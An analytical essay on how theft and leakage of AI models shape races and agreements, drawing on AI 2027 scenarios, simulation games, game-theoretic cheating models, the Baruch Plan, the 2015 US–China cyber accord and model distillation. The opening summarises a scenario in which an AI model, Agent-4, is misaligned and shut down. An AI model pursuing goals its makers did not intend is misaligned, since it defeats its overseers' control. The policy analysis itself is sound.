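The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down. In the second, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, its most capable model, after learning that it is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. The theft doesn't cause the slowdown, and a more intense rivalry would, if anything, make the decision to shut down Agent-4 harder.

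In that ending, the United States brings its computing power together under outside oversight and builds a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), China's AI is also superintelligent by then but is misaligned and less capable, and the United States negotiates a deal. The United States therefore negotiates from a lead it has kept despite the theft. The deal is a better fit for the earlier argument that a strong leader can still gain from bargaining than for the idea that vulnerability forces a leader to bargain.

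Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the story, was less sure that a lead would result in talks. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he imagined the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. China might consider a drastic step such as striking American data centres, and a deal was only the best case. The extra months that the leader gains from security also give its rival time to see that it is losing and decide to attack.

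Even if China steals nothing, domestic competitors may use up the extra time. OpenBrain's competitors in the original story are three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario has two American companies only one month behind. A leader with so short a lead would lose it by pausing for five weeks.

### What happened in simulation games

People have also acted out these situations in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, usually the United States, China and a technology company from each country.

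Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to pursue, and can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The teams are working towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a final roll determines whether each team's system is safe.

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across the games, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave no count. Its frequency is weak evidence of how often real theft would succeed, because the designers gave every team a score for "cyber power" and built hacking into the rules. Late in a game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, and the hackers could then succeed even when companies and their government combined their defences. Many victims were unaware of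 the danger until late in the game, when they learned that all their earlier progress might have been for nothing.

A theft on the last turn could change the game very quickly. Sometimes it set off cyberattacks or military attacks, and sometimes it brought the two blocs to the negotiating table. In other games nobody reacted, and both sides rolled to see whether their AI was safe. The facilitators thought such thefts usually made a bad outcome more likely, and they considered poor security one of the most likely triggers for a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

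Their account of negotiations supports tlevin's concern about time. Talks at the end of a race usually failed to find terms that suited both states, and teams often broke agreements they had drafted in a hurry. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Teams had the best prospects when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and eventually signed treaties with rigorous verification.

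These findings are closer to the judgement of three experienced observers than to the result of an experiment. The observers were the game's facilitators, who also designed it and co-wrote the study, and they had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players were mostly educated Europeans and North Americans, many of whom worked on AI or were training to, and they may have played Chinese leaders quite unlike the real ones. Nobody ran matching games with and without theft, so the study can't show whether the same players would have negotiated more if their models had been safe from theft.

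The games also give reason to doubt that a leader would use extra time well. No team delayed its final system because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players may be more reckless near the end of a game than they would be in real life. But tlevin similarly worried that X might spend its 17 months trying to grab power if it could work in secret. tlevin wanted developers to be required to tell the public about models this powerful, partly so that the public could press X to negotiate.

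## How theft affects making and keeping an agreement

Even if two rivals both want to limit AI and have time to negotiate, theft can affect who has to sign an agreement, what it can limit and whether the signatories keep it.

### Copies outside the deal

If only two developers have a dangerous model, they can restrict its use by agreeing with each other. If a third has stolen a copy, or an employee has published the weights, the agreement needs the consent of everyone who has a copy. Suppose each holder is 90% likely to join and comply, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them will is 81% with two holders, 59% with five, and 35% with ten. A thief is also awkward to negotiate with, because joining might mean admitting the theft, and the others may not know that the thief has a copy.

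This matters more for some agreements than for others. A ban on training better models needs the consent of those with enough chips to train them, and the thief may not be one of them. A ban on using an existing model to design weapons needs the consent of everyone who has the few chips required to run it.

An agreement can stop its members from building better models, but it can't reliably undo a leak. An AI developer can delete its own copies of a model's weights, but it can't prove that it kept none, and it can't delete a thief's copies. By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, inspectors could check that the missiles were gone. Because a leak may be impossible to undo, there is a reason to sign an agreement before anyone builds the model it covers.

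A freeze on development would also make earlier thefts more valuable. A stolen model soon falls behind while developers are racing, but if they all stop, a model stolen just before they sign the agreement stays as good as anything they have.

### Stealing after signing

An agreement might allow one party, or a joint project, to have a model that nobody else may build. Another party could then steal that model without breaking its promise not to train one. Inspectors looking for large training runs wouldn't detect the theft, because copying a file doesn't require a large data centre. The agreement could also forbid theft, but inspectors would find compliance with that rule much harder to check.

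Stolen methods can also help a cheater. If a method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the cheater has to hide only half as many chips. But if every party gives up its most capable models and builds no more, there is less to steal. Agreements that leave someone holding a forbidden model therefore depend most on security.

Theft can also destroy trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a state that discovers a rival's secret data centre will wonder how many others it has missed. They suggest that a violator could regain some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. This would work less well after a theft, because a thief can open its data centres to inspectors but can't show that it hasn't kept a copy of what it stole on a disk elsewhere.

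Even so, states that steal from each other sometimes reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while spying on each other, and in 2015 the American and Chinese presidents announced a common understanding about cyber theft. Spying can also help a state check whether its rival is complying. Theft probably damages trust more when the thief has promised not to steal, or when it takes what the agreement was supposed to control.

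### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie modelled two states that have an agreement and must each decide whether to break it in secret. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one cheats and the other finds out, they race, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Neither state gains by cheating if:

value of winning × chance of no catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1

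Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a cheater's rival finds out quickly, the cheater has about a 50% chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8, so the agreement holds. If the cheater can build a long lead before its rival notices, its chance might be 90%. Cheating is then worth 1.44, and the agreement fails. The break-even chance of winning is 62.5%. In Aarne and Petrie's example, where winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, it is 74%.

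In their model, the cheater's chance of winning depends heavily on how quickly its rival detects the violation, but theft could also affect it. Suppose a cheater with a long lead wins 90% of the time if its rival fails to copy its AI model, and 50% if the rival succeeds. If the rival succeeds 70% of the time, the cheater's overall chance of winning is 62%, and the agreement barely holds.

Theft can also help a state that cheats on an agreement. Starting from a stolen model takes less time and fewer chips than training a new one, so the state's rival may notice the cheating too late. If this raises the cheater's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, cheating becomes worthwhile.

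| Situation | Cheater's chance of winning | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival notices early | 50% | 0.80 | Yes |
| The cheater builds a long lead that nobody can copy | 90% | 1.44 | No |
| The rival copies the same lead 70% of the time | 62% | 0.99 | Just |
| The cheater starts from a stolen model and the rival notices late | 75% | 1.20 | No |

An agreement is safer if honest parties can steal from cheaters, but less safe if cheaters can steal from honest parties. No party can set up its security to get only the first effect, because nobody knows in advance who will cheat.

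Some evidence suggests that AI leads don't last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. However, companies were openly releasing models during that time. A cheater would hide its model, so its rival might take much longer to catch up.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledged that a state would probably rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5, cheating is worth 1 even with a 50% chance of winning, and the agreement is close to failing. Theft makes losing less bad, so it could make a state less afraid of the race that follows if its rival catches it cheating. But theft also makes winning less valuable. If it transfers half a point from the winner to the loser, cheating at even odds is still worth 0.8.

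### What inspectors might take

Honest parties can catch cheating sooner if they can inspect one another, but an inspector may learn more than whether the other side is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem has prevented many agreements. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no inspection meets both requirements.

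In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can pay a cost *k* to try to arm in secret, and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Let *G* be what the cheater gains from success, compared with the punishment it would otherwise face, and let *S* be the total benefit of the agreement to both sides. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, an agreement can deter cheating if:

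[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, since the other party can withdraw its rewards when it detects an attempt or when a successful one becomes apparent. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain.

If *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and λ is 10%, the chance of detection has to be at least 33%. If the honest side can copy much of what the cheater builds, *G* might fall to 30, and a chance of 11% would be enough. But if a stolen model doubles the cheater's chance of success to 20%, with *G* still at 50, the chance of detection has to be about 88%. Inspections that thorough might give inspectors a good opportunity to steal the developer's models.

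Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on several attempts at arms control, including the one in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had stopped, inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam lived and to the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide. An AI developer that turns inspectors away because it fears theft could also look as if it is hiding a violation.

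The negotiations that led to the 1987 missile treaty went better. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. It later proposed inspecting only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military was resisting inspections more to hide its incompetence than to protect its strength.

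These cases show that the trade-off mattered in some major negotiations. According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But they examined only a few settings, so their study can't show how often the trade-off was the main obstacle.

### Why AI may be harder to inspect

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies used in weapons by how easily an observer could tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy used each technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they may learn about many other things while inspecting a technology that is widely used.

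Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they raised no wider security concerns, and they recognised that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

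AI has both problems, and Vaynman and Volpe thought this would prevent international controls on its military uses. They developed the argument in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where they rejected proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors from such an agency would probably need to see a developer's algorithms and training data, and how the developer used the model.

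The chapter instead proposes an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise through measures such as putting identifying marks in military software or running it on special chips and separate networks. These measures wouldn't limit how capable AI became, but they would make later limits easier to check. According to the chapter, a cartel is possible only if secret leads are short, cheating brings a limited advantage and the rules don't expose companies' secrets. Leakage could help meet the first two conditions, while the third may require strong security.

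Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism depends on what inspectors need to see. To check a limit on the size of training runs, they might need to know only how many chips a developer used and for how long. To check a ban on military uses, they would have to know much more about the model and its users. In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggested that states could instead agree on rules about behaviour whose effects others can observe. But other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which might be too late if a single misuse could cause a catastrophe.

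### Inspection without copying

A developer with strong security can let inspectors see more. For example, limits on outgoing data would let inspectors leave with test results but not with the model's weights. Hiding the whole project, however, would keep out inspectors as well as thieves.

Aarne and Petrie propose building this kind of security into AI chips. Each chip would have an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could confirm how much computing power a developer had used to train a model, or which safety tests it had run, without revealing the developer's methods. Even a military data centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only brief statements that other states could verify.

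The chips could also block the transfer of weights to any device without the same protection. A state could then let a rival run its model privately on protected chips without letting the rival copy it. This would give rivals something like the access to one another's models that Habryka wanted, and less reason to steal them.

But the system would have to be extremely secure. A secret training run would need a large number of compromised chips, while a thief might need only one to extract a model. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in a thousand finished devices, chosen at random. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single compromised device. Factory oversight and secure packaging would help, but the system still seems better suited to detecting a large secret project than to preventing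 one theft.

Each side would also have to trust that the other hadn't built a backdoor into the chips. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the equipment together, justifying each choice to each other. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. That might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which they think would be acceptable.

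Aarne and Petrie also compared chips that only report violations with chips that block them. If the chips only report, the other side can respond at once, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning near 50%. But everyone still has unrestricted computing power, so a very fast race could start if the agreement breaks down. If the chips block forbidden work, a state that finds a way around the controls can race ahead while its rivals' chips still block them from catching up. Blocking could therefore make cheating more tempting, even though cheating would be harder.

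Much of this is a plan for technology that doesn't exist yet. Aarne and Petrie expected that early versions might be improvised and might not be designed to satisfy every country. An agreement signed soon would probably have to rely on simpler checks, and developers would have to accept a greater risk of theft.

### States left out

An agreement among a few powers with strong security avoids some of these difficulties, because fewer governments have to trust one another and fewer people hold the models. But it leaves everyone else exposed to the members' mistakes, with no say in what the members build. Strong security also prevents outsiders from copying the technology, which may have been their best chance of catching up.

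Vaynman and Volpe's chapter describes an openly two-tier system, with stricter rules for countries outside the cartel. They cite as a precedent the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate exports of nuclear technology. The group kept sensitive technology from India until 2008, when India won a disputed exemption. Vaynman and Volpe expect outsiders to adopt the cartel's standards in return for military AI or security guarantees. They also argue that the United States and China couldn't manage AI alone, because the European Union, other countries and private companies have significant capabilities too.

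Outsiders have less reason to cooperate if they get little from the agreement. In the cheating model, suppose an excluded state gets 0.3 from the agreement, while members get 1. If winning is still worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the state does better by racing once its chance of winning exceeds about 19%. Members can lower the state's chance of winning by protecting their AI models from theft, or they can give it more reason to cooperate by sharing the benefits of the agreement.

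Aarne and Petrie's chips could help with sharing, since members could let other countries use their models without giving them the weights. The chips could also give more states a say if they accepted new rules only when enough governments approved. But governments could abuse that power. For example, if the chips needed approval from a majority of three blocs to keep working, two blocs could threaten to shut down everyone's chips unless the third met their demands.

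States that are behind would do better to ask for a share early. Aarne and Petrie warned that these states may no longer have the economic or military power to insist on one once the leaders are far ahead. Until they get a share, states that are behind can try to steal the members' models without breaking any promise under the agreement.

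## Atomic secrets and the 2015 US–China accord on cyber theft

The United States has twice negotiated with a rival that was stealing its secrets. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy after Soviet spies had passed on details of its bomb, and the talks failed. In 2015 it asked China to stop hacking American companies for commercial gain, and China promised not to conduct such hacking. Unless the United States negotiated because it couldn't keep its secrets, these cases don't support the idea that vulnerability leads to coordination.

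### Why scientists expected secrecy to fail

In June 1945, about a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists in Chicago working on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, warned the US government of an arms race. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) accepted that secrecy could preserve the American lead for a time, but thought it "foolish to hope that this can protect us for more than a few years".

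Their reasons had little to do with spies. British scientists already knew most of what the Americans knew, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide it. In peacetime, the project's own scientists would scatter to universities and continue related research. The United States couldn't count on controlling all the uranium either, because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, probably had large deposits of its own. As in the earlier illustration, a rival would build its own bomb soon enough that preventing theft couldn't preserve the American lead.

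They estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. A larger arsenal wouldn't make the United States safe, since an enemy could still destroy its cities in a surprise attack. Apart from moving people and industry out of the big cities, the only protection they could see was an international agreement with effective controls. They wanted one because they feared attack, and the failure of secrecy mattered because it meant that other countries would soon be able to attack.

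If the government didn't expect an agreement, the Franck Report advised it to delay even a demonstration of the bomb, so that other countries would join the race reluctantly and without knowing that such a weapon worked. The bomb's feasibility was therefore a valuable secret in itself, and the United States revealed it at Hiroshima eight weeks later.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 based a plan on similar reasoning. Consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote it for a State Department committee. They started from a declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. They acknowledged that the monopoly claim was controversial, because some people doubted that other countries had the necessary industry.

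The consultants rejected a ban that relied only on inspectors, because much of the work of producing atomic power is the same as the work of making a bomb. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question individuals and would see industrial secrets. The consultants wanted an international authority to own the uranium, run every dangerous plant, and spread the plants among several countries. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, which would warn other countries.

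*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also distinguished between what the United States knew and what it had built. Negotiators would have to reveal some theory early on, and the report estimated that a rival who learned all the American theory might save a year or so, or no significant time. The factories, stockpiles and practical skills would stay in American hands until later stages. AI developers can make a similar distinction between algorithmic secrets and chips, but model weights don't fit it because, unlike a bomb, they are a finished product that a thief can copy.

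### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch changed the consultants' plan considerably. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, with the United States giving up its bombs only at the end.

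Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, described this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process after giving up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and the plan asked it to show both at the start.

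The Soviet counterproposal reversed the sequence by putting disarmament first. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a history by the US Department of Energy, the plan had failed by early 1947.

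Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that the plan faced enough obstacles to defeat it several times over. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described. The inspectors would also have found the facilities that American bombers would need to hit. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb and thought he could catch up. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

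Many American officials weren't eager for a deal either. They wanted the bomb to defend Europe, where the Soviet Union had larger conventional forces, and they expected the American monopoly to last a long time.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Time before other countries caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior science officials | September 1944 | As little as four years |
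| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the head start |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | From November 1945 | Usually 20 years |
| The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants | March 1946 | A profound change within 5 to 20 years |

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Groves's forecast was the furthest off, but he had the most influence. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he convinced Truman that the American monopoly would last, and secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from arguing against him effectively. Groves was also relying on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of production.

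The United States therefore negotiated as if it were a secure leader. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to one with larger concessions because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. This fits the argument that a leader who feels safe has less reason to bargain. But Stalin would probably have refused a more generous offer, so a more worried United States might still have failed to reach an agreement.

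### What the spies saved, and what Washington knew

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs, a scientist who had come from Britain. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary (1995) of the historian David Holloway's work, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, couldn't tell his colleagues about the spying, so he used the sources' reports to suggest promising lines of research at meetings. His colleagues then did the research themselves.

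With this information, Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project, but they felt no urgency even when the United States was about to test its first bomb. They began a crash programme only after Hiroshima, so seeing the bomb work apparently did more to start the race than years of secret reports. According to the New York Review of Books, Kurchatov could then have anything he asked for, and he followed the American route to the bomb. He obtained uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and later from new mines in Central Asia.

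The United States also gave some information away. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and define what people could safely make public. He also wrongly believed the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with American reactors. Groves removed the mention from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the omission.

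Nobody knows exactly how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists cites unattributed estimates of about two years. If those are right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in about 1951 without the spies, still long before Groves expected. Even with their help, it had to build an enormous industry, and one historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe thinks its programme cost more than the American one.

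American leaders knew the Soviet Union was trying to steal the bomb. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Canada, defected with 109 top-secret cables. CrimeReads recounts that on 12 September the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told Truman about Gouzenko's claim that the bomb was now the top priority for Soviet espionage. That was nine months before Baruch presented his plan.

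Truman knew that spies were at work, but not how much they had taken. The Soviet atomic test in 1949 surprised most American intelligence officials and military planners. The Moscow Times (2019) reports that one spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, Oscar Seborer, remained hidden for 70 years. Since Truman expected the monopoly to last, the theft gave him little reason to offer more. The case is a weak test of whether vulnerability makes a leader negotiate, because Truman didn't know how vulnerable the United States was.

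The atomic case is a better test of what happens when people discover a theft. After the Soviet spying became public in February 1946, support for international control fell among both officials and the public. Some scientists also became less supportive, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's description of a book by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Truman found that pursuing cooperation would be political suicide, especially after this news.

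Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy. Relations were also getting worse for other reasons. At about the same time, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in March. But the discovery of the spying seems to have made Americans want to guard the bomb more closely rather than share control of it.

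Zaidi and Dafoe thought credible information about the Soviet programme could also have given American leaders a reason for war. Several generals and commentators wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and in Zaidi and Dafoe's view, American overconfidence may have weakened support for this. A front-runner that learns its monopoly is about to end may negotiate, but it may also use its advantage while it still can.

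### What China promised in 2015

The theft that led to the 2015 accord went largely one way, from the United States to China. According to FBI figures cited by The Cipher Brief, economic espionage by computer rose 53% between 2014 and 2015, and 95% of the incidents were linked to the Chinese government. These are American figures, so they can't show what the United States was taking from China. China publicly denied responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). Obama said the US government didn't carry out cyber espionage for commercial gain.

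The United States threatened sanctions before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015. The Council on Foreign Relations later wrote that the threat seemed to have worked, but asked whether China was only trying to avoid sanctions and protect the summit. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* notes that senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how well this was working. *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reported that Obama was still threatening sanctions on the day of the announcement.

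The promise covered only theft for commercial purposes. The Diplomat (2018) notes that this careful wording exempted a wide range of other espionage, which the United States wanted its own agencies to be able to continue. Both governments could therefore go on stealing military and diplomatic secrets without breaking the promise.

Vulnerability to theft gave the United States a reason to seek the accord, but it gave China no reason to accept. China had more to lose from sanctions than from American commercial spying, which Obama said didn't exist. The accord is therefore evidence that a victim of theft can sometimes get a promise to stop by threatening a different kind of harm, but it is poor evidence that two rivals who can steal from each other will agree to stop. The accord also covered only theft, and neither country promised to develop any technology more slowly.

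### Whether the theft stopped

Intrusions by Chinese groups probably fell, at least for a while. The best-known figures come from FireEye, a security company that studied 72 groups over almost three and a half years. SC Magazine reports that FireEye found these groups broke into organisations in the United States and 25 other countries significantly less often. FireEye still knew of at least two American firms that Chinese hackers broke into in 2016. According to Fortune (2016), the hackers had left themselves a way back in, but FireEye saw no evidence that they had taken data.

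FireEye sells protection against hackers and could count only the intrusions it detected. The US government was more cautious, and in June 2016 a senior official told reporters that the administration wasn't ready to say China was fully complying. Representative Will Hurd told SC Media that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had later testified that China had not stopped spying on American businesses. Representative Ted Lieu told the magazine that the accord had clearly been a success because hacking had decreased, although it still happened every day. The two accounts are compatible, since China could have stolen less without stopping.

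People disagreed more about why the intrusions fell. MIT Technology Review quotes an official, Carlin, who compared American indictments, sanctions and diplomacy to a giant "No trespassing" sign. FireEye gave some credit to American pressure and public attention, but also pointed to changing policies within China's government and military. Some experts questioned whether China's central government had ever cared much about purely commercial theft, which would mean it had promised to give up something it didn't particularly want.

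An article in Lawfare gives some evidence against that explanation. Its author's colleagues at FireEye found that Chinese spying on genetic research companies fell dramatically after the accord, even though Beijing's economic plan prioritized genetic technology. China appears to have held back, for a time, in at least one field where it had good reason to steal. But these were FireEye's internal figures, and they can't be used to separate the effect of the accord from that of the sanctions threat or changes inside China.

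The reason Chinese intrusions fell matters to anyone who wants a similar accord on AI. If the threat of sanctions caused the fall, the promise would last only as long as that threat remained credible. If China was changing its intelligence services anyway, intrusions might have fallen without the promise.

In a report in spring 2018, the US Trade Representative said China had violated the accord. Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, noted that this report helped prepare the way for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the Trade Representative had a reason to present a strong case. The State Department said only that it was monitoring China's compliance and might seek further talks.

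Independent analysts disagreed about whether China was complying. CNAS (2018), an American think tank, found fairly little evidence of obvious violations but thought the accord's ambiguous terms made violations hard to prove. It also expected more capable hackers to keep targeting the secrets China wanted most. Later that year the Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded from interviews and public reports that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany. Segal, discussing the findings for the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Beijing had adapted after the initial fall. The accord therefore seems to have reduced detected theft for a year or two and then weakened.

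The exemption for other espionage would be an even bigger problem for AI. A government that stole a company's model weights could use the same file to sell a service, plan a cyberattack or speed up military research. It could say it had stolen the file for national security, which the 2015 wording allows. An accord meant to protect AI models would have to forbid stealing them for any purpose.

### Why the 1972 missile treaty is different

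The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 may look like a better precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union chose to remain vulnerable to each other. They limited their missile defences so that each could still destroy the other in retaliation. Neither could gain by attacking first, and neither had to build more missiles to get through the other's defences.

Vulnerability to theft doesn't discourage theft the way vulnerability to missiles discourages an attack. A state that launches missiles at a nuclear power can expect destruction in return, whereas a state that steals a model gets the model and may never be caught. The 1972 treaty worked as long as neither side exploited the other's weakness, but theft can even out an AI race only if someone steals. The deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed is closer to the missile case because it threatens to destroy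 an advance rather than share it.

The superpowers could accept a limit on nuclear arms in 1972 without losing much, because each was already sure it could retaliate. But Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

A similar treaty for theft would require each side to promise not to protect its secrets too well. The 2015 accord instead left both sides free to improve their security and forbade some kinds of theft. Weak security would also be dangerous in a way that weak missile defences were not, because many criminals and smaller states could steal poorly protected models, whereas very few countries had long-range missiles in 1972.

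Theft may have helped the superpowers reach agreement eventually, by bringing military equality sooner. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that such equality might have made a balanced deal easier to find in 1946. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies may have wanted equality because they feared what one side would do with a monopoly. But the number of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The missile treaty came 23 years after the first Soviet test, which the spies are usually estimated to have brought forward by only about two years.

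## How much capability leaks through distillation

Copying a rival's AI model by distillation takes far less than copying the atomic bomb, for which the Soviet Union needed spies and then an enormous industry. American developers and security agencies say Chinese companies have distilled rivals' models on a very large scale since late 2024. If they are right, the leading developers have been racing for about two years while rivals copied them, so distillation offers a rare chance to see how leakage affects a race.

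### What a student gets from its teacher

The copier sends prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model, the student, by adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's answers to those prompts more probable. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash (Toner, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). The industry objects only to copying that the teacher's owner hasn't authorised, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls adversarial.

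In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a prompt describes a patient's symptoms, and the teacher gives "flu" a 70% chance of being the next word, "cold" 20% and "pneumonia" 10%. If *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for a word *w* and *q*(*w*) is the student's, training tries to reduce:

matching probabilities: −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

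The sum covers every word the teacher might have written, so one prompt gives the student all three diagnoses and how likely each is. A paying customer usually sees only the word the teacher actually produced. If that word is *v*, training tries to reduce:

imitating text: −log *q*(*v*)

The two quantities are equal when averaged over many answers, so imitation can eventually teach the student the same thing, but much more slowly. A copier would need about 180 answers to this one prompt to estimate the 20% probability given to a cold to within roughly three percentage points.

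In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explained that outside developers have to imitate a model's text because commercial services don't reveal the information they would need to match its probabilities. He thinks "synthetic data" describes the practice better than "distillation".

Imitation is most useful for starting a model on something it can't yet do well. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A follower could use a frontier model's answers to similar problems for a first round of training, but it would still have "A TON of work" left before its model came close to the best Chinese ones.

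Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The student has to make its own attempts, which uses most of the computing power, so the copier can't save that computing power by substituting the teacher's answers. The teacher can still supply tasks or grade the attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, as a grader, but Lambert thought the number of samples was too small to have had much effect. He expects distillation to become less important because developers now get more of a model's performance from reinforcement learning.

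The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. According to Lambert, the teams behind the leading fully open reasoning models have struggled to get good results from the strongest teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and researchers can't easily predict when.

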